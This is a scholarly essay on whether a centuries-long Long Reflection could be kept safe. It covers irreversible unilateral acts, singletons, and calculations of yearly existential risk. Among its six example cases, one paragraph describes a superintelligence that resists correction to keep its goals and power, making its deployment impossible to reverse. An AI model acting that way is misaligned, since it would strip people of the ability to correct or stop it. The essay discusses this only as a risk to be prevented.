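# Whether a Long Reflection could be kept safe for a thousand years: yearly risk, coordination and the singleton

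## The Long Reflection and the argument against its feasibility

The Long Reflection is a proposed period, lasting centuries or more, in which humanity would study what is of value and put off irreversible decisions. The standard example of such a decision is whether to settle other star systems, since a civilisation that spreads through the galaxy would carry its moral mistakes with it. The idea was popularised by William MacAskill and Toby Ord, two Oxford philosophers who helped to start effective altruism, a movement of people who try to find out how to do the most good with their money and careers. MacAskill described the proposal in two podcast interviews in 2018, and Ord gave it a central place in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on the dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

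In *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), MacAskill says the Long Reflection can begin only once humanity has reduced the risk of extinction and similar disasters to "basically zero". By then people would also have far more technology, intelligence and knowledge of the world than anyone has now. They would spend tens of thousands of years without moving to the stars or building civilisation to any one plan, while perhaps 10 billion of them worked on the question of what is valuable.

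Michael Aird, posting as MichaelA, collected further passages from the interview in *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020). In them, MacAskill wanted as little lock-in as possible. Lock-in means that a state of affairs, such as a set of values or a regime, has become practically impossible to change. People would commit in advance only to things that look good on almost any moral view, such as better knowledge of the facts, more empathy and more cooperation. MacAskill allowed that, if some disagreements proved permanent, one part of civilisation might pursue art and flourishing while another pursued pure bliss.

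In Ord's sequence, humanity first reaches existential security, then undertakes the Long Reflection, then acts on what it has learned. *What is existential security*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives his definitions. An existential risk is one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse or an inescapable dystopia. Existential security is a condition in which that risk is low and stays low. The yearly risk need not be zero, but it must either keep falling or stay extremely low, because even a very small constant risk makes a catastrophe practically certain over a long enough time. *Existential security*, a reference entry on the same site, divides the first stage into two steps, with humanity dealing with the most pressing risks and then virtually eliminating all future ones.

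Ord's version of the reflection is fairly relaxed. In the passages of *The Precipice* that Aird quotes, the ultimate aim is a final answer about the best future for humanity, but people can act before they have it. They need enough confidence in the broad shape of what they want before each step that could fix a large part of the future. Life and progress in most areas would continue meanwhile. Ord compares the reflection to the Renaissance, when intellectual projects ran for several centuries across many fields.

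### Why anyone would wait so long

The case for waiting starts from past moral errors. Kant was an early advocate of universal democracy and international cooperation, as Wiblin and Harris note, but he also thought that women had no place in civil society and that the races differed in moral worth. Aristotle was serious about ethics and far ahead of his time on many subjects, yet he defended slavery. MacAskill infers that people today are probably making equally serious mistakes without noticing. If so, it would be foolish to build anything permanent on present moral opinion.

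The other half of the case is that the delay looks short compared with the time humanity could have left. In his second interview, *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill* (Perry, 2018), MacAskill put the time left on Earth at half a billion to a billion years, and the time before the stars burn out at a hundred trillion. A thousand years is 0.0002 per cent of half a billion, and a million years is 0.2 per cent. He compared the reflection to the time a person spends thinking before choosing a career.

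MacAskill also hoped that people who disagree about the best future might all agree to find out what it is first, which would give them a common goal to coordinate around. That hope is reasonable for people who feel unsure of their values. Someone who is already certain has much less to gain from waiting, and a good deal to lose if the inquiry reaches a different conclusion.

Proponents differ widely on the length. Ord guesses "centuries (or more)", with longer still for projects such as settling other galaxies. MacAskill spoke of 10,000 years in January 2018 and of perhaps a million by September, but shortened this to "many centuries" in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Larks (2022) quotes that phrase when criticising the idea in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*. The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, wrote of "perhaps tens of thousands of years" in its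 research agenda, and the EA Forum's *Long reflection* cites Wei Dai's figure of "thousands or millions of years". Aird suspected that humanity would and should spend less than 10,000 years on it.

A thousand years is a fair test case given that range. It is longer than the shortest reading of Ord's "centuries" but only a tenth of MacAskill's first figure, so the test uses a fairly modest version of the proposal. If humanity could not keep a reflection safe for a thousand years, it would be even less able to keep one safe for 10,000 or a million. Success at a thousand years would still leave open whether the longer versions are feasible. The figure also has some basis in Ord's own account, since he told an interviewer that the reflection should aim at a consensus that people in a thousand years would still accept.

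MacAskill has since become less attached to this plan. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he presents the Long Reflection as one version of viatopia, a halfway stage from which society is well placed to reach one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. Safety remains a problem for this broader idea, because his provisional list of what such a society might need includes very low levels of catastrophic risk, an ability to coordinate, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn its arrangements.

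### How the objection arose

Comparing a thousand years with half a billion counts the delay only as lost time and leaves out what might happen during it. Lukas Gloor, whose 2018 article on priorities Aird excerpts, had noticed a related gap in the thinking of people who want to leave the hard moral questions to wiser descendants. They tend to assume that those descendants will be in charge. But if careful and modest philosophers are in charge, most of the ways the future could go badly have already been avoided. Gloor worried about the other futures, where events pass a point of no return before anyone has finished thinking.

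In July 2020, a reader called Sanjay commented on Aird's post, asking how anyone could be stopped from unilaterally taking an action with a long-term impact on humanity. He thought a totalitarian world government could do it, but assumed the proponents didn't have that in mind. He also asked how to get everybody to take part, which is an easier question. Aird answered that nobody expects everyone to become a philosopher, and that many people might contribute only by keeping the economy going.

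Aird first narrowed the problem of unilateral action. He argued that the Long Reflection requires people to hold back only from actions that they are not yet confident will avoid major, irreversible mistakes. Minor actions and very clearly good ones can go ahead, even if they have long-term effects. He then recast the question in terms of yearly risk, asking how humanity could get existential risk low enough each year to be confident of keeping its potential for the whole reflection, without locking in its current best guess merely to stop somebody else from locking in something worse. He did not think anyone had a detailed answer.

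Aird did offer a reason for hope, which is that a humanity that reaches the Long Reflection will already have had to reduce existential risk, and will probably have learned how to handle problems of this kind in the process. This is plausible, since only civilisations that coped with those risks would get that far. Still, the skills may not carry over as well as Aird hoped. Almost nobody gains from a nuclear war or an engineered plague, so nearly everyone has an interest in preventing them. But an actor who breaks the reflection by starting to settle space may expect to gain a great deal.

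A month later Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, criticized the order of the stages. He argued that to eliminate the risk of nuclear war, the best understood risk on Ord's list, humanity might need a global government or a single dominant power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. But whether to create such an order is the kind of momentous decision that people were supposed to leave for the reflection. He said the same of human enhancement. If people must augment their minds before they can reflect well, they will have already settled one of the main questions they were supposed to reflect on. Stocker added that it would be rational for some self-interested actors to break the reflection early, and that only authoritarian institutions could stop them.

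The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning. In October 2021, he rejected the whole scheme in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (Hanson, 2021). In the excerpts posted on the forum in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* (Schubert, 2021), he thought it would take a "world government" because he counted much ordinary social change as practically irreversible, so that government would have to prevent far more than a few disasters.

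### The argument in five premises

The argument below combines points made separately by Sanjay, Aird, Stocker and Hanson, none of whom makes the whole argument. Stocker comes closest, but never uses the word "singleton", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Each point is on its own line to make it easier to test. Let T be the intended length of the reflection in years.

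1. A reflection of length T succeeds only if no irreversible unilateral action ends it.
2. So the yearly risk must stay close to zero throughout.
3. Many independent powers that coordinate as they do today cannot achieve that.
4. A singleton could.
5. A singleton helps only if it has suitable values, and what is valuable is the very thing that the reflection is there to find out.

According to this argument, a Long Reflection is hardly feasible. Coordination between separate powers is too weak to protect it, and a singleton, the one arrangement strong enough, seems to require answering in advance some of the questions the reflection is meant to settle.

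In the first premise, an irreversible unilateral action is one that a single actor can take without the others' consent and that permanently closes off much of what humanity could have chosen. The premise gives only a necessary condition, so a reflection might run its full term and still disappoint. Stocker doubts that there is one best way of life to discover, since good values can exclude each other. Larks fears that people would reason worse in a world without growth or serious competition, because contact with hard practical problems keeps people's thinking honest. Hanson thinks people might get used to the arrangement and never end it. Someone could accept all of these objections to the project's worth and still believe it would be perfectly safe. The feasibility argument assumes that the reflection would be worth having and concerns only whether it would last.

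In the second premise, yearly risk is the probability that such an act, or another event that ends the reflection for good, happens in a given year, if none has happened before. How close to zero it must be depends on T and on the risk budget, which is the total probability of failure one is willing to accept over the whole period. Ord mentions a strict budget of this kind, spread over all future centuries, in an endnote that Aird quotes. The objection counts against Ord's first stage, existential security, as much as his second. Existential security is a low risk that stays low, so if separate powers cannot hold the yearly risk down for a thousand years, humanity under those powers has not reached it, whatever it has managed in the short run. A defender who replied that the premise causes no trouble because existential security comes first would be assuming what is in dispute.

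The words "as they do today" limit the third premise to present institutions, and better ones might escape it. Ord suggests guarding the most drastic options by delaying humanity's ability to choose them, or by requiring a large supermajority, as many constitutions do for amendments. Such rules work well on people who put their plans to a vote, but by themselves they don't stop an actor who goes ahead without asking, which was Sanjay's worry. The argument also leaves out any option between today's coordination and a singleton. A reader who thinks separate powers could build and maintain something much stronger than today's treaties can accept all five premises and still reject the conclusion.

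Premise four is only that a singleton could keep the risk low, not that it would. A singleton powerful enough to stop everyone else from ending the reflection could also end it itself. This is why the argument needs the fifth premise. It is also why the plan appears circular, since people need the right values to set up the singleton and need the singleton to find the right values.

The circularity is inescapable only if the singleton has to know the whole moral truth from the start. It needs only suitable values, meaning values that would lead it to protect the reflection, leave its outcome open and act on the result. MacAskill was wary of handing over more than that. In the interview with Perry he imagined obedient AI systems running the economy, and said that it would be "quite a reckless thing" to tell them to work out what is right and then do it. He preferred to let them argue and to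 leave the judgement with people, at least for a very long time. Ord considered whether humanity should lock in nothing except the minimising of lock-in, then backed away even from this, in favour of a commitment that later generations could overturn, though with great difficulty. He saw the awkwardness of having to close a few options before the inquiry begins in order to keep most of them open.

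## Which actions would have to be prevented

The number of actions humanity would have to prevent depends on what "irreversible" and "unilateral" cover in the first premise. Preventing half a dozen dangerous acts might resemble inspecting nuclear plants, but if the terms cover most of the ways people change the world, nearly everyone would have to be supervised.

### When an act is irreversible

Any act is irreversible if one describes it narrowly enough. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that time runs in one direction, so someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working can never get the afternoon back. Permanence alone also doesn't make an act worth preventing. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but no special principle is needed to prevent it. The definition in the first premise therefore requires that the act close off much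 of what humanity could have chosen.

A definition of irreversibility also needs a timescale. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, found 91 scientific articles that made substantial use of one or both terms. About three quarters of the articles never defined them. Some authors meant a loss that nobody could ever reverse, such as an extinction. Others meant a change that is irreversible only relative to some period. The UN's climate panel, for instance, calls a changed state irreversible if natural recovery would take much longer than the period of interest. By that definition, the loss of a glacier that needs 5,000 years to grow back is irreversible on a town planner's timescale but not on a geologist's.

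A Long Reflection would have to consider the whole future that its conclusions would guide, which MacAskill put at half a billion years or more on Earth alone. A war that set science back by 300 years would be horrific for the people who lived through it, but their descendants could still resume the inquiry and act on the result. Fewer acts would therefore count as irreversible than for a government planning the next century.

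Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, separates thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word. For a reflection, it is more useful to sort acts by what would stop people from undoing them. Physics makes some acts impossible to undo, even with unlimited money and goodwill. People could undo others in principle, but only at enormous cost. Far more acts merely have lasting effects. The founders of a city shape how people live there for centuries, but later generations can rebuild it or move away.

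Effects become harder to undo by degrees, as Sunstein notes, so there is no obvious point at which a lasting effect becomes irreversible. Economists who study option value, the value of keeping a choice open, suggest where to draw the line. In a 1974 article that Sunstein discusses, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher imagined authorities deciding whether to open a redwood forest to loggers before they know what the forest is worth. The authorities can always log later, but they can't put the old trees back, so it is worth paying something to wait for better information.

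The same reasoning applies to settling space. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plan has a 60 per cent chance of being good, with a gain of 100 units, and a 40 per cent chance of being bad, with a loss of 100. Acting at once has an expected value of 60 − 40 = 20. If people wait until they know whether the plan is good, and go ahead only if it is, the expected value is 60, minus any loss from the delay. Waiting therefore adds up to 40 units. Now suppose that people could undo a bad plan, losing only 10 units in total. Acting at once then has an expected value of 60 − 4 = 56, and waiting adds at most 4.

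That advantage grows with the value sacrificed to reverse the mistake, until the sacrifice reaches 100, the size of the loss itself. Past that point, undoing the mistake would be worse than living with it, so nobody would do it and the act is practically irreversible. But the people in charge at the time would make that comparison, and if their values have changed, they may not see a loss at all.

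As Sunstein warns, a decision can also risk irreversible losses whichever option is chosen. Cutting fossil fuel use, for example, may mean more nuclear power, which has its own permanent risks. Waiting to settle space also causes permanent losses, because the expansion of the universe carries some galaxies out of reach while people deliberate. A ban on all irreversible losses would therefore rule out the Long Reflection itself, so its defenders have to claim that waiting loses much less than a mistake would.

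### When an act is unilateral

An actor here can be a person, a company, a government or an alliance that decides as one. Its act is unilateral if it needs nobody else's consent and is enough by itself to bring about the result. If the result would have happened even if the actor had held back, because thousands of others were doing the same thing, no single actor caused it.

Others must be able to stop a unilateral act in time, not just object to it or punish it afterwards. Their ability to do so changes with technology. An act that takes the resources of a superpower in one century may be within reach of a small company in the next, so the number of actors to watch would probably grow over a thousand years even if the list of acts stayed the same.

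### Six cases

Human extinction is the clearest permanent loss, because it closes off every option at once. Buhr and colleagues mention technologies that might bring back extinct species, but nobody would be left to operate them. It is less clear whether anyone could cause human extinction alone. A government with a large nuclear arsenal can start a war on its own, but the war might not kill everyone. A small group with an engineered pathogen might one day be able to.

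Self-replicating probes are spacecraft that build copies of themselves from the material they find on arrival. A government, a company or a rich enthusiast with the first one would need no help after the launch, since one small craft could in time take over a star system and send out more. Whether the launch is irreversible depends on the destination. Because the universe is expanding, even a pursuer travelling at the speed of light could never catch a probe that had a long enough lead on its way to a distant galaxy. A probe sent to a nearby star stays within reach, but pursuers would have to fight whatever it had built by the time they arrived. In both cases humanity loses territory, along with the chance to agree on how to share it before anyone claims it. The reflection on Earth could continue, but its conclusions would apply to less territory.

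A message to extraterrestrials cannot be recalled, because a radio signal travels at the speed of light and nothing can overtake it. A single observatory with a powerful transmitter could send one. The message closes off no options unless somebody receives it, in which case humanity may have given away information it would rather have kept for a later meeting. Stocker lists contact with aliens as a momentous decision, together with space colonisation, geo-engineering and changes to the human genome. Nobody knows how likely a bad result is, but contact belongs on the list because of how bad the result might be.

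A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than people at almost everything. Switching it off would be physically possible, but it might resist correction, acting to keep its goals and its power when people tried to change them. If it were capable enough to succeed, nobody could reverse its deployment in practice, and humanity would lose every option that the system's goals ruled out. A single developer could deploy such a system, perhaps without realising what it had built.

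Germline editing changes genes in eggs, sperm or embryos, and later generations inherit the changes. One clinic could do it in secret, but one edited family among billions of people would barely alter the human future, and a later clinic could probably reverse the edit. The result would be different if most parents chose edited children for several generations. Stocker doubts that humanity could undo a deliberate transformation of human nature. But editing on that scale would require the choices of billions of parents, none of whom could make the change alone.

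A world government is unilateral if one power imposes it by conquest, but not if every state agrees to it by treaty. Stocker expects some political reforms to be as hard to reverse as changes to human nature. That is plausible for a world government, even though nothing physical makes it permanent, because the officials who would have to dissolve it would also control its army. They could prevent a change to any other political system and, if they chose, stop the reflection as well.

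### Aird's short list and Hanson's long one

Unlike most human activity, each of these cases might turn out to be a disaster with no remedy. Aird's narrower rule therefore restrains people only where they are not yet confident of avoiding such a disaster. They could still think about risky acts and argue for them. They could also introduce a new vaccine, because almost everyone is already confident that vaccines are good, or build an opera house, because that is a minor matter.

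Since Aird's test depends on confidence, the list would change as people learned more. If astronomers established that no one was in range of a radio signal, messages to extraterrestrials could be removed from the list. But someone about to launch a probe is probably confident already, so the test has to rely on a judgement that humanity reaches together rather than on that person's own. Otherwise, the people it should restrain would pass it.

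Hanson denies that the list of prevented actions could stay short. He argues that many small local choices are correlated because people act alike, have similar expectations and come to want similar things. Within a few decades, these choices often add up to broad, deep changes that are enormously difficult to reverse, even where reversal is possible in principle. Hanson considers this normal, so he thinks only a world government could prevent it for centuries.

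Climate change is a good example of the mechanism. No single driver or power station warms the planet noticeably, but some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, as Sunstein notes, and their concentration can keep rising even while yearly emissions fall. Life-extending medicine would be harder to resist. Suppose researchers gradually learn to stop ageing. Each treatment is a private decision with an obvious benefit, and within a century or two most people no longer die of old age. Stocker counts greatly extended lifespans among the questions the reflection would have to consider, but by then patients would have settled that question one at a time. To keep it open, a government would have to refuse them treatment.

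A defender can answer that a change may be very hard to reverse and still leave most of the future open. The present world population could not realistically return to hunting and gathering, but the adoption of farming did not stop people from asking what is valuable or acting on the answer. On this view, humanity can allow great social change as long as it keeps the ability to inquire and change course.

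This answer needs a limit on how hard a change can be to undo before it counts as irreversible. Without one, hardly anything short of extinction is irreversible, and even a dictatorship would pass the test as long as someone might overthrow it one day. A better limit compares how hard a change would be to undo with how bad it would be to live with. By that standard, much of what worries Hanson is harmless, since people could live with it. The exception is change in what people want. If a society slowly stops caring about the inquiry, nobody will be left who wants to reverse the change, however easy that would be.

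Drift of this kind is irreversible but not unilateral, because the result would have been the same if any one person had chosen differently. It therefore falls outside the first premise, and Hanson's argument doesn't show that some rogue actor would end the reflection. But drift can still ruin the reflection, and it is harder to guard against in one respect, because nobody breaks a rule at any point. It also doesn't happen at a particular time, so it is hard to include in a calculation of yearly risk.

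Concern about drift is already part of the proposal. In the passages of *The Precipice* that Hanson quotes, Ord's examples of bold and potentially irreversible actions include improving human biology genetically and giving people the freedom to adopt many new biological forms. A legislature might grant that freedom in a single vote, but the irreversible change would come from the millions of people who then used it.

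### Ord's principle and its exceptions

Ord's guiding principle is to minimise lock-in or, put positively, to preserve humanity's options. He saw that this can't mean preserving every option, because some options destroy others. Keeping open the option of deliberately causing human extinction, for example, preserves one possibility but endangers all the others, which is a reason to close it off.

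Ord preferred his two devices, delay and a large supermajority, to a permanent ban on such options. A permanent ban would rest on the assumption that people could never discover, after long thought, that extinction was for the best. Either device would leave open that remote possibility while making it less likely that humanity died out by accident.

A supermajority rule applies once people have the technology. Delaying the technology works earlier, since nobody can launch a probe that nobody knows how to build. But delay requires authorities to supervise research, and much of the knowledge behind a dangerous machine also has harmless uses. A supermajority rule lets a minority block change, which is part of Hanson's fear that the regime would never end. The rule also does very little against drift, because nobody proposes drift or puts it to a vote.

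Existential security itself locks something in, since it binds humanity to avoid existential catastrophe. Ord's softer commitment, which later generations could overturn, loosens that constraint but doesn't make it neutral, because somebody still has to decide before the inquiry which dangers justify closing an option and who will enforce the decision. The EA Forum entry on the Long Reflection adds that reducing risk and keeping moral options open conflict so often that it may make no sense to treat security and reflection as successive stages. Ord himself allowed for some overlap, since he thought that any ethical question more urgent than security should be explored at the same time.

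How much power the reflection's guardians need depends on which list they have to enforce. To enforce Aird's list, they could concentrate on the few places where someone might build a probe, a deadly pathogen or an uncontrollable AI system. This fits Ord's guess that existential security needs only a "bare minimum" of binding international rules, enough to stop actors in one or two countries from endangering everyone. This policing would be narrow but would still have to be extremely reliable.

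To prevent everything on Hanson's list, the guardians would have to control ordinary social change, including which treatments people buy, how they have children and what they teach their children to want. The feasibility argument requires only the shorter list, because its first premise concerns unilateral acts. A defender could also propose an intermediate list that restricts germline editing, say, but leaves most social change alone. Hanson accepts that it might be possible to slow change in a few limited areas, but only for limited times, and this restriction would have to last for a thousand years.

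## How low the yearly risk must be over a thousand years

Under the second premise, the yearly risk must stay close to zero, whichever list of acts the guardians enforce. A short calculation gives the exact limit for any length of reflection and any acceptable total risk.

### If the risk is the same every year

Let h be the yearly risk, and suppose for now that it never changes. The reflection survives its first year with probability 1 − h. If it does, it survives the second with the same probability, so its chance of lasting two years is (1 − h)², and its chance of lasting T years is (1 − h)^T. To keep the total probability of failure within a budget ε, that chance must be at least 1 − ε. Solving for h gives:

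h ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^(1/T)

When ε is small, the right-hand side is very close to ε/T, the budget divided by the number of years. A 1 per cent budget over a thousand years allows a yearly risk of about 0.01/1,000, or 1 in 100,000. Simple division is too strict for large budgets, because it adds up the yearly risks as if the reflection could fail more than once. For a 50 per cent budget it gives 1 in 2,000, while the exact formula allows about 1 in 1,440.

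| Risk budget | Highest yearly risk over 1,000 years | The same risk per century | Highest yearly risk over 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,500 | 1% | 1 in 95,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 1,440 | 6.7% | 1 in 14,400 |

If the yearly risk is 1 per cent, the chance of a Long Reflection lasting a thousand years is about 0.004 per cent, or 1 in 23,000, and it would more likely than not fail within 69 years. Even at 0.1 per cent a year, its chance of lasting the full thousand years is only 37 per cent.

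In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) warns against confusing the risk in one period with the cumulative risk over many. In his example, humanity stays on Earth for a billion years, and even a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving that long requires a risk below about 2 in a million per century. A thousand-year reflection is far less demanding because it lasts ten centuries instead of ten million.

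In *The Precipice*, Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the coming century at one in six. If that risk stayed constant, humanity's chance of lasting ten centuries would be (5/6)^10, or about 16 per cent. *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025) reports the same result as an 84 per cent risk over a thousand years.

Spread evenly over the century, Ord's figure is a yearly risk of about 1 in 550. Humanity would have to cut that risk by a factor of about 2.6 to have an even chance of completing the reflection, by about 17 to meet a 10 per cent budget, and by about 180 to meet a 1 per cent budget. "Close to zero" could therefore mean very different levels of risk. Whether the gains from reflecting would justify accepting only an even chance is a separate question. The factors may be larger, because Ord's estimate might not include every act that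 would ruin the reflection, such as one company settling distant galaxies early.

### If the risk changes over time

In *The expected value of the long-term future*, Sittler (2018) lets the risk differ from one period to the next. The chance of survival is then the product of the chances of surviving each period, (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_T). When the yearly risks are small, this product depends almost entirely on their sum, so safer years can make up for a dangerous one, but not for many. Under a 10 per cent budget, a decade at 1 per cent a year would use up nearly all of the allowance for the millennium.

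Constant risk is a bigger problem for people who want humanity to be safe indefinitely. To survive the hundred trillion (10^14) years until the stars burn out with a total risk of 0.1 per cent, humanity would need a constant yearly risk of 10^-17. That is a hundred billion times lower than the 10^-6 needed for the same total risk over a thousand years.

The alternative is for the risk to fall fast enough that the sum of all future risks is finite. Suppose it starts at one in six per century and halves every century. Humanity then has about a 70 per cent chance of lasting ten centuries, and almost exactly the same chance of lasting forever, because the later risks add so little. A slower fall may not be enough. If the risk were 1/6 in the first century, 1/12 in the second, 1/18 in the third and so on, the sum would grow without limit and a catastrophe would be practically certain eventually,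 though the chance of lasting the first ten centuries would still be about 60 per cent.

A thousand-year reflection can therefore succeed without permanent safety, but safety that begins only after the thousand years doesn't help it. In one of Sittler's examples, the risk is 10 per cent a century for a thousand years and then drops permanently to 0.1 per cent. The expected duration of civilisation is about 35,000 years, but humanity has only a 35 per cent chance of surviving the first thousand, so a reflection that began at the start would probably fail.

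### If nobody knows the risk

People planning a reflection wouldn't know h. Suppose they think h is equally likely to be one in a million or 1 per cent. The chance of lasting a thousand years is then the average of the chances in the two cases, 0.5 × 99.9 per cent + 0.5 × 0.004 per cent, or about 50 per cent. Nearly all of that 50 per cent comes from the low-risk case.

Averaging the two risks first would be a mistake. The average is about 0.5 per cent a year, and a reflection known to face that risk would have less than a 1 per cent chance of finishing. Economists have found the same effect in discount rates, which planners use to mark down future benefits. A comment on the EA Forum post *the discount rate is not zero* cites the economist Martin Weitzman's result that the average rate over long periods depends on the lowest plausible one.

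Uncertainty of this kind makes long survival more likely than a calculation from the average risk would give. Sittler quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who argued that nobody knows enough to give humanity less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving for a billion years. Sittler doesn't find this decisive, because surviving a billion years means surviving ten million centuries. If the risk in each century is independent, even a one in a million risk per century makes survival virtually impossible.

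The uncertainty also doesn't make a small budget easier to meet. In the example, planners with a 10 per cent budget would have to be at least 90 per cent sure of being in the low-risk case before they began. A safe century would provide some evidence for that case, since a yearly risk of 1 per cent would probably have ended the reflection by then, but it would raise their confidence only from 50 per cent to about 73 per cent.

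### How anyone could know that the risk is low

The obvious evidence is a run of clean years, in which nothing went wrong. If the yearly risk is h, the chance of n clean years is (1 − h)^n, which is close to e^(−hn). That chance falls below 5 per cent once hn exceeds about 3. So after n clean years, people can say with 95 per cent confidence that the yearly risk is below 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

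To support a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, the record would have to be about 300,000 years long. Even for the 10 per cent budget, it would have to be about 28,000 years long. A thousand years without trouble would show only that a reflection's yearly risk was below 0.3 per cent, and a yearly risk of 0.3 per cent would give it about a 5 per cent chance of lasting another thousand years. The record would also have to come from similar conditions throughout, which can't be expected while people keep inventing things.

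To be confident that the risk is low, guardians have to understand the mechanisms that could end the reflection. Suppose anyone launching an illegal probe must get past three safeguards: controls on the parts, inspectors at launch sites, and a fleet that can intercept the craft. If each safeguard fails once in 50 attempts, and the failures are independent, only one attempt in 125,000 succeeds. Guardians can test each safeguard separately with mock attempts. By the rule of three, 150 tests without a failure would support a failure rate below 1 in 50, and guardians could run that many within a few years. With one real attempt a year, the three safeguards would keep this risk within a 1 per cent budget over the thousand years, though the risk would grow with the number of people who try.

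The weakness of this method is that it assumes the safeguards fail independently. A government that secretly wanted a probe might control the factories, the inspectors and the fleet, so that all three safeguards failed at once. Mock attempts wouldn't reveal this unless they were designed to test for it.

The safety argument could also have an unnoticed flaw in its theory, model or arithmetic. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that when experts calculate the probability of a disaster, they are giving its probability on the assumption that their argument is sound. If the chance of such a flaw is much larger than the calculated probability, the calculation gives little reassurance.

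Ord and his colleagues used the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) also considers it and suggests a chance of something like 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 that the collider's safety assessment is in error. The estimate is partly based on a finding that one in ten articles in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had flawed statistical results, which is a crude guide because physicists probably check an argument about the destruction of the Earth more carefully than an ordinary article.

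If a safety argument contains an error, the risk it calculates no longer applies, though disaster won't necessarily follow. Suppose experts calculate a 0.1 per cent chance that the reflection fails within a thousand years, but there is a 5 per cent chance that their argument is flawed, in which case the chance of failure is 50 per cent. The overall chance of failure is then 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.5, or about 2.6 per cent, almost all of which comes from the possible flaw.

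On those figures, nobody could show that the reflection met a 1 per cent budget, even if it did. A 10 per cent budget would allow the argument almost a 20 per cent chance of being flawed. A realistic defender of the Long Reflection should probably aim for about 10 per cent.

### Published estimates of the risk

Natural hazards are the only part of h with a long enough record. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years to put an upper limit on the yearly risk from all natural causes together, including undiscovered ones. They reasoned much as in the rule of three, but with different cut-offs. If the yearly risk were above 1 in 14,000, humanity would have had less than a one in a million chance of surviving so long, so they ruled out such a risk almost completely. With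 a cut-off of one in ten instead of one in a million, they concluded that the yearly risk is probably below 1 in 87,000. The two-million-year record of the genus *Homo* lowers that limit to 1 in 870,000.

The record may understate the risk, because people could only study it if their ancestors had survived, however unlikely that was. Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues modelled this bias and found it small under most assumptions. If the risk had been very high, the few human species that survived long enough to do science would mostly have developed it unusually quickly, and so would have a short record behind them. The bias is severe only if it was almost impossible for scientists to appear early, which they consider implausible. Their limits on the risk also agree with fossil evidence of how fast mammal species die out.

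Ord estimates natural risk at 1 in 10,000 over the next century. At that rate, it would add up to about 0.1 per cent over a thousand years, a tenth of even a 1 per cent budget.

Human-made risks have no such record. The world has had at least two nuclear powers since 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, and there has been no nuclear war in the 77 years since. By the rule of three, this shows only that the yearly risk of nuclear war has averaged less than about 4 per cent. If the risk had been 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for all 77 years would have been nearly half.

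Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite President Kennedy's view that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 were "somewhere between one out of three and even". They suppose that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction. Even with the lower of Kennedy's odds, the risk of extinction that year would be about 1 in 3,000, roughly three times the yearly risk that would keep the total over a thousand years to 10 per cent. It was an exceptional year, and both numbers are guesses. A war could also end the reflection without killing everyone, if the survivors never recovered.

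The broader estimates are also matters of judgement. *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad 2023) lists Ord's one in six alongside two others. Martin Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, put the chance of civilisation collapsing by 2100 at 50 per cent. Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks gave a median estimate of 19 per cent for human extinction by the same date. The table below converts them all into yearly risks, assuming each yearly risk stays constant.

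| What the estimate covers | Basis | Yearly risk | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural extinction, strictest test (2019) | 200,000-year record | below 1 in 14,000 | above 93% |
| Natural extinction, looser test (2019) | 200,000-year record | probably below 1 in 87,000 | probably above 98.8% |
| Existential catastrophe (Ord, 2020) | one author's judgement | about 1 in 550 | 16% |
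| Extinction (Oxford conference, 2008) | median of participants | about 1 in 440 | 10% |
| Collapse of civilisation (Rees, 2003) | one author's judgement | about 1 in 140 | under 0.1% |

The last three rows measure different things, and a civilisation that collapsed might recover and resume its reflection. Still, all three are well above the yearly risk of 1 in 1,440 that would give the reflection an even chance of lasting a thousand years.

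### Whether the risk will fall

Many people who give high estimates expect the danger to pass. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", in which a civilisation acquires the power to destroy itself and either learns to limit that power or perishes. On the time of perils hypothesis, existential risk is high now and will stay high for a few centuries, then fall permanently to a very low level. Ord's plan depends on something like this, since humanity is supposed to reach existential security before it starts to reflect.

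Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is poorly supported. People consider the present dangerous because new technology can do unprecedented harm, and future technology will be even more powerful. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) likewise concludes that further breakthroughs will probably make more devastating weapons possible. Anyone who expects the risk to fall therefore has to explain why humanity will get better at managing it.

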